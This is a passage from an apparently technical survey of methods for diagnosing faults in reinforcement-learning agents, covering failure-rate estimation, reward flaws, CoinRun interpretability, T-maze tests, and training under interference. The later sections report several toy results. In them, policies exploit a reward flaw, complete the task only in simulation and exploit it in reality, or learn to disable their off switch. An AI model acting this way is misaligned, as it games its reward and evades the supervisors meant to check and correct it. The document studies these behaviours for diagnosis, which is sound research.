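Here $p(x)$ is the normal probability of a start, $q(x)$ is the probability with which the researchers draw it, and $C_t$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. A failure from a start drawn ten times as often as normal counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average even if $f$ is inaccurate, provided that $f$ is never zero where the agent can fail. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts, compared with 510,000 for random starts.

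The search depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways to the final one, but the dangerous starting conditions can change as the agent improves. When the researchers reran one humanoid from the starting conditions that had made it fall during training, it did not fall, although it still fell from others. Failures that only a skilled agent survives long enough to encounter would be especially hard to predict from weaker versions.

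Strong action noise is therefore useful even though it changes the policy. The noisy policy's failures suggest which starting states to test, and running the original policy from those states can show whether it fails there too. An experimenter can then perturb the actions in runs from the dangerous states, where failures are common enough to study.

### When the reward is wrong

An analyst who judges every change by the return cannot tell when the return rewards the wrong thing. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) includes a small task with a deliberate flaw of this kind. In its "real" stage, completing the task earns 2, exploiting the flaw earns 3 and aborting earns −3, so a random choice among the three earns 0.67 on average. Ignoring the task's supervisor, the criticality at this step is 2.33 for a policy that exploits the flaw and 1.33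 for one that completes the task. An analyst using action perturbation would therefore judge the exploit to be the better-handled decision and recommend it as a correction to the policy that completes the task.

The flaw can be subtler. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, a separate paper from their repair benchmark, trained a simulated car on a four-lane motorway with the reward

$$r = -1 \cdot [\text{collision}] + 0.4\,\tilde v + 0.1\,\tilde \ell$$

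where $\tilde v$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and $\tilde \ell$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. Over the first 4 million training steps, the car learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.85. After that it learned to speed up. It crashed more often, but the reward for speed more than made up for the penalties. Three steps at 30 metres per second instead of 20 earn an extra 1.2, which exceeds the penalty for one collision. If an analyst perturbed this car's actions, slowing down would often appear to be a mistake.

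An analyst who has recorded outcomes other than the return can score the same perturbed episodes on those instead. In Targeted Causal Reduction, for example, $Y$ could be the number of collisions or the smallest distance to another car. In an invented example, accelerating at one moment adds 0.6 to the speed reward and raises the chance of a collision by 20 percentage points. The return rises by 0.4, which looks like an improvement, but scoring speed and collisions separately shows both effects.

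This solution covers only faults that someone has thought to measure. Yu and colleagues found the bugs in a network simulator's reward because the simulated attacker had visibly failed to take over the network. When an exploit looks like success, there is no visible failure to investigate.

### Same actions, different reasons

If two policies choose the same actions in every state that the perturbed episodes reach, the experiment gives the same results for both, even if their networks work differently. Running more such episodes does not distinguish the policies, but the difference between their networks can still matter for a repair.

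In 2020, researchers with full access to an agent's network studied its failures in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and saws. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the saw when it reappeared. The researchers traced many of its failures to the network's lack of memory, which meant that it chose each action from the current image alone. Replaying the level with a different move in mid-air would show that drifting less avoids the saw, but the result would be the same for an agent that had seen the saw all along and misjudged the distance. The replay therefore could not show whether the agent needed a memory or more training.

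The researchers used attribution, which calculates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers the network's output, to find the objects that the network was responding to. They then tested this interpretation by editing the weights to stop the agent from detecting saws. In 10,000 levels, failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes barely changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the original agent, saws caused failures in 32.2% of levels. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws that the researchers had not found. Access to the network gives better evidence of how a policy works than perturbing its actions does, but the resulting explanation may still be incomplete.

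A black-box experimenter could also have tested the memory explanation by removing the enemy and replaying the level. If the agent then avoided the saw, that would have shown that the hidden view caused the failure. That test changes the environment, and it requires someone to suspect the enemy first.

### Changing the environment

Déletang and colleagues, whose T-maze experiment exposed an agent that followed the floor, used a similar test for memory. A patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates whether the reward is at the left or right end of the maze. The agent can see only one square in each direction, so the patch is out of sight by the end of the corridor. The researchers tested one agent with an internal memory and one without. The agent without memory walked along the wall on the side of the reward, so its position served as its memory. Near the end of the corridor,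 the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The table gives the probability of reaching the correct end.

| Cue and treatment | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, push to the wrong side | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, push to the wrong side | 0.996 | 0.004 |

An experimenter could push the agent the same way by overriding several moves in a row, but isolated random moves would probably not carry it across the corridor.

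Some faults appear only in situations that the agent's actions cannot produce. Déletang and colleagues trained another agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a room, and its success rate in such rooms was 0.965. When they moved the reward, the rate fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The agent's actions cannot move the reward, so perturbing them in the usual rooms could never reveal this drop.

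Changing the environment takes more work than perturbing actions. An experimenter can perturb every action without any idea of what is wrong, because the list of actions is short and known. An environment has too many features to test them all, so each test needs a hypothesis. Déletang and colleagues note that the floor in their T-maze was easy to spot, but they do not expect this in general and do not know how to automate the search.

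### Changing the state

For policies whose state is a short list of variables, a computer can search through possible changes systematically. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, start from one decision and look for the smallest changes to the state that would alter it. They measure the distance between two states as

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{numbers}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{categories}} [x_j \neq x'_j]$$

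Moving a taxi by one square counts as a distance of 1, and so does changing the passenger's location. The algorithm checks the policy's action in every state at distance 1. It continues to the neighbours of any state where the action stays the same and stops at any state where it changes. The connected set of states with the same action is the *robustness region*, and the nearest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*.

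In Taxi, a standard grid task, a fully trained policy picked up the passenger when the taxi was on the passenger's square. The region around this decision contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, so the policy was responding to the right variables. When the same policy was driving south to fetch a passenger, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly drove north from that position, and its region contained only that one state.

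Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a small region as precision when the taxi picks up a passenger and as confusion when it drives, so the size alone does not show whether a decision is good. The method also does not measure the return. In MiniGrid, they describe a decision as brittle because moving the agent by one square changed its action from going forward to turning right. But the room was empty, and several routes to the goal may have been about equally short, so the change may have reduced the return only slightly. Measuring the criticality of the decision would show whether it did.

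The search runs no episodes and can cover states the policy would never reach. It can therefore expose a weakness that perturbed episodes would miss, but it can also draw attention to situations that never arise. The search requires a deterministic policy. Large regions take so many queries that Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops at the nearest changes. They add that the results may be hard to interpret if the variables are raw pixels.

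### Using the policy's parameters

Perturbation begins after training, so it cannot identify the experiences that taught the policy a habit. With the parameters and the training records, an analyst could try. Rachum and colleagues propose describing a behaviour as a number $m(\pi)$ that measures how strongly a policy exhibits it. For a car that drives too close to others, the measure is

$$m(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[1 - \pi_\theta(\text{slower} \mid o)\right]$$

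where $D$ is a fixed set of situations in which another vehicle is close ahead. The measure is the average probability that the policy does not slow down. Because the situations are fixed, the calculation needs no new episodes, and the analyst can work out how a small change to each parameter in $\theta$ would affect $m$.

That makes it possible to trace the behaviour back to training. Rachum and colleagues suggest adapting an existing method to calculate, for each recorded training step $z_i$,

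$$I_i = \left\langle \nabla_\theta\, m(\pi_\theta),\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, z_i) \right\rangle$$

Each training record's score is the product of two gradients. The first is the direction in which changing the parameters would strengthen the behaviour, and the second is the record's contribution to the training update. A positive product indicates that the record encouraged the behaviour. The analyst could then check what the highest-scoring records have in common.

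Rachum and colleagues built a measure of the car's collision behaviour from six hand-picked situations and followed it through training, but they have not yet run an explanation method on it. The scores from such a method would cover only one training update at a time, and would miss cases where an update led the agent to collect different data later. Choosing the situations is also difficult. A measure based on a policy that starts to overtake 20 metres behind another car may give a low score to a policy that overtakes just as often but starts at 10 metres.

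### Policies trained while something changed their actions

Perturbation experiments treat the undisturbed policy as the normal case. But during training, a safety filter, a human supervisor or a faulty motor may have changed the policy's actions before they took effect. The policy may then have adapted to those changes, which are missing from the experiment.

In an invented example, a robot can walk along a cliff edge in 10 steps or take a safer route of 14, and it loses 1 point per step. During training, random disturbances gave it a 1% chance per step of falling from the edge, which would lose it another 100 points. It therefore lost about 20 points on average on the edge route, so it learned to take the longer one. If an analyst tests the robot without the disturbances, changing a few moves at a time, steering it towards the edge will improve its score by up to 4 points, and its caution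 will look like a fault.

Langlois and Everitt show that whether a policy adapts depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both learn the value of an action from the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, but they estimate the second part differently:

$$\text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } R + \gamma\, Q(S',A')$$

Q-learning updates its values as if the agent will take the best action next, even if a supervisor always prevents it. It therefore learns the policy that would be best without the supervisor. Sarsa's result depends on which next action $A'$ it uses in the update. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the action the policy would have chosen, so it also learns as if there were no supervisor. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action the agent carried out, so it accounts for future interference but not for interference with the current action.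 Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, so they adapt to the supervisor in every way that increases that reward.

In the task with the flawed reward, the agent first chooses between a simulation and reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. The simulation pays 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, a supervisor first checks what the policy would do in the simulation and forces it to abort if it would exploit the flaw there. In a second task, the agent can press a button that disables its off switch. In a third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The average rewards in the table follow from the task's rules.

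| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

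A perturbation experiment run only in the simulation would mislead the analyst about the last policy. The policy completes the task there for 0 points, although exploiting the flaw would earn 1, so the analyst would conclude that it is honest but overlooks a better action. Outside the simulation, it exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt call the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa policies arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

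Similarly, the importance of a detour to the button depends on the off switch. While the switch works, the detour raises the return, and perturbing it reveals this. If the analyst removes the switch, the same detour looks like wasted steps.

The analyst should therefore find out which algorithm trained the policy and what could change its actions during training, then run the experiment with and without that interference to see which decisions depend on it. Langlois and Everitt's theory covers algorithms that store a separate value for each state-action pair, and requires the agent to carry out every action in every state repeatedly. A filter that always blocks a dangerous action breaks that condition. Their experiments did not include PPO, which trained the pendulum and table-tennis policies, so they do not show how those policies would respond.

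### Working without a simulator

Measuring criticality, replaying an altered step and restarting from a critical state all require returning to an earlier moment. Déletang and colleagues note that an analyst cannot do this when there is no realistic simulation, as with an agent that acts in the real world, or when the analyst has only limited use of one, as with proprietary technology.

The researchers' alternative is to reason from similar agents. In their example, one of two gates opens at random, and the room behind each contains a red and a green reward. The analyst sees an unknown agent take the red reward in one room and wants to know what it would have done in the other. The researchers trained one reference agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and built a causal model from their behaviour. The model gave a probability of 0.992 that the unknown agent would have taken red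 in the other room too. Nobody can check this answer by experiment, and it depends on the assumption that the unknown agent resembles one of the reference agents.

Randomised comparisons still work on a real machine, because they do not require replaying the same moment. An experiment as large as the table-tennis study would be impractical, but a narrower question can be tested in far less time. Suppose that delaying a robot's forward swing raises its hit rate from 60% to 70%. With 180 balls for each version, the difference would be twice its standard error. At one ball every five seconds, the test would take half an hour.

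An analyst can use many simulated episodes to find a promising correction, then test it on the real machine with a few hundred attempts. This method does not reveal faults that come from differences between the simulator and the machine. Perturbing the machine's actions directly could reveal them, but the experimenter has to keep the shifts small enough not to damage the machine, so faults that appear only under large disturbances stay hidden.

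Discrete actions also increase the number of episodes required. With a continuous action, every episode includes a shift at every perturbed step and so contributes to every estimate. But if a policy chooses among six actions and the experimenter replaces its choice 10% of the time, each of the five alternatives appears at a given step in only 2% of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, that is 200 examples, and their average has a standard error about seven times as large as an average over all 10,000.

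If a policy sees only images, an experimenter can still perturb its actions and estimate how a shift at each step affects the return. The omega map is also unaffected, because its only input is the shifts. Images cause difficulty for the tau map, which needs a variable for everything the policy's success might depend on. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. With 32 bumps for each number at each of 75 steps, the map would have about 29 million weights. Even if the analyst could fit them, a pixel has no fixed meaning, because it may show the ball at one moment and the table at the next.

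Kekić and colleagues suggest using segmentation, which divides an image into objects, or saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a network's output. With segmentation, the tau map could still use the positions of the ball and the racket. But the explanation would depend on segmentation finding the right objects, and the map could not show anything it left out, such as a shadow that the policy had learned to follow.
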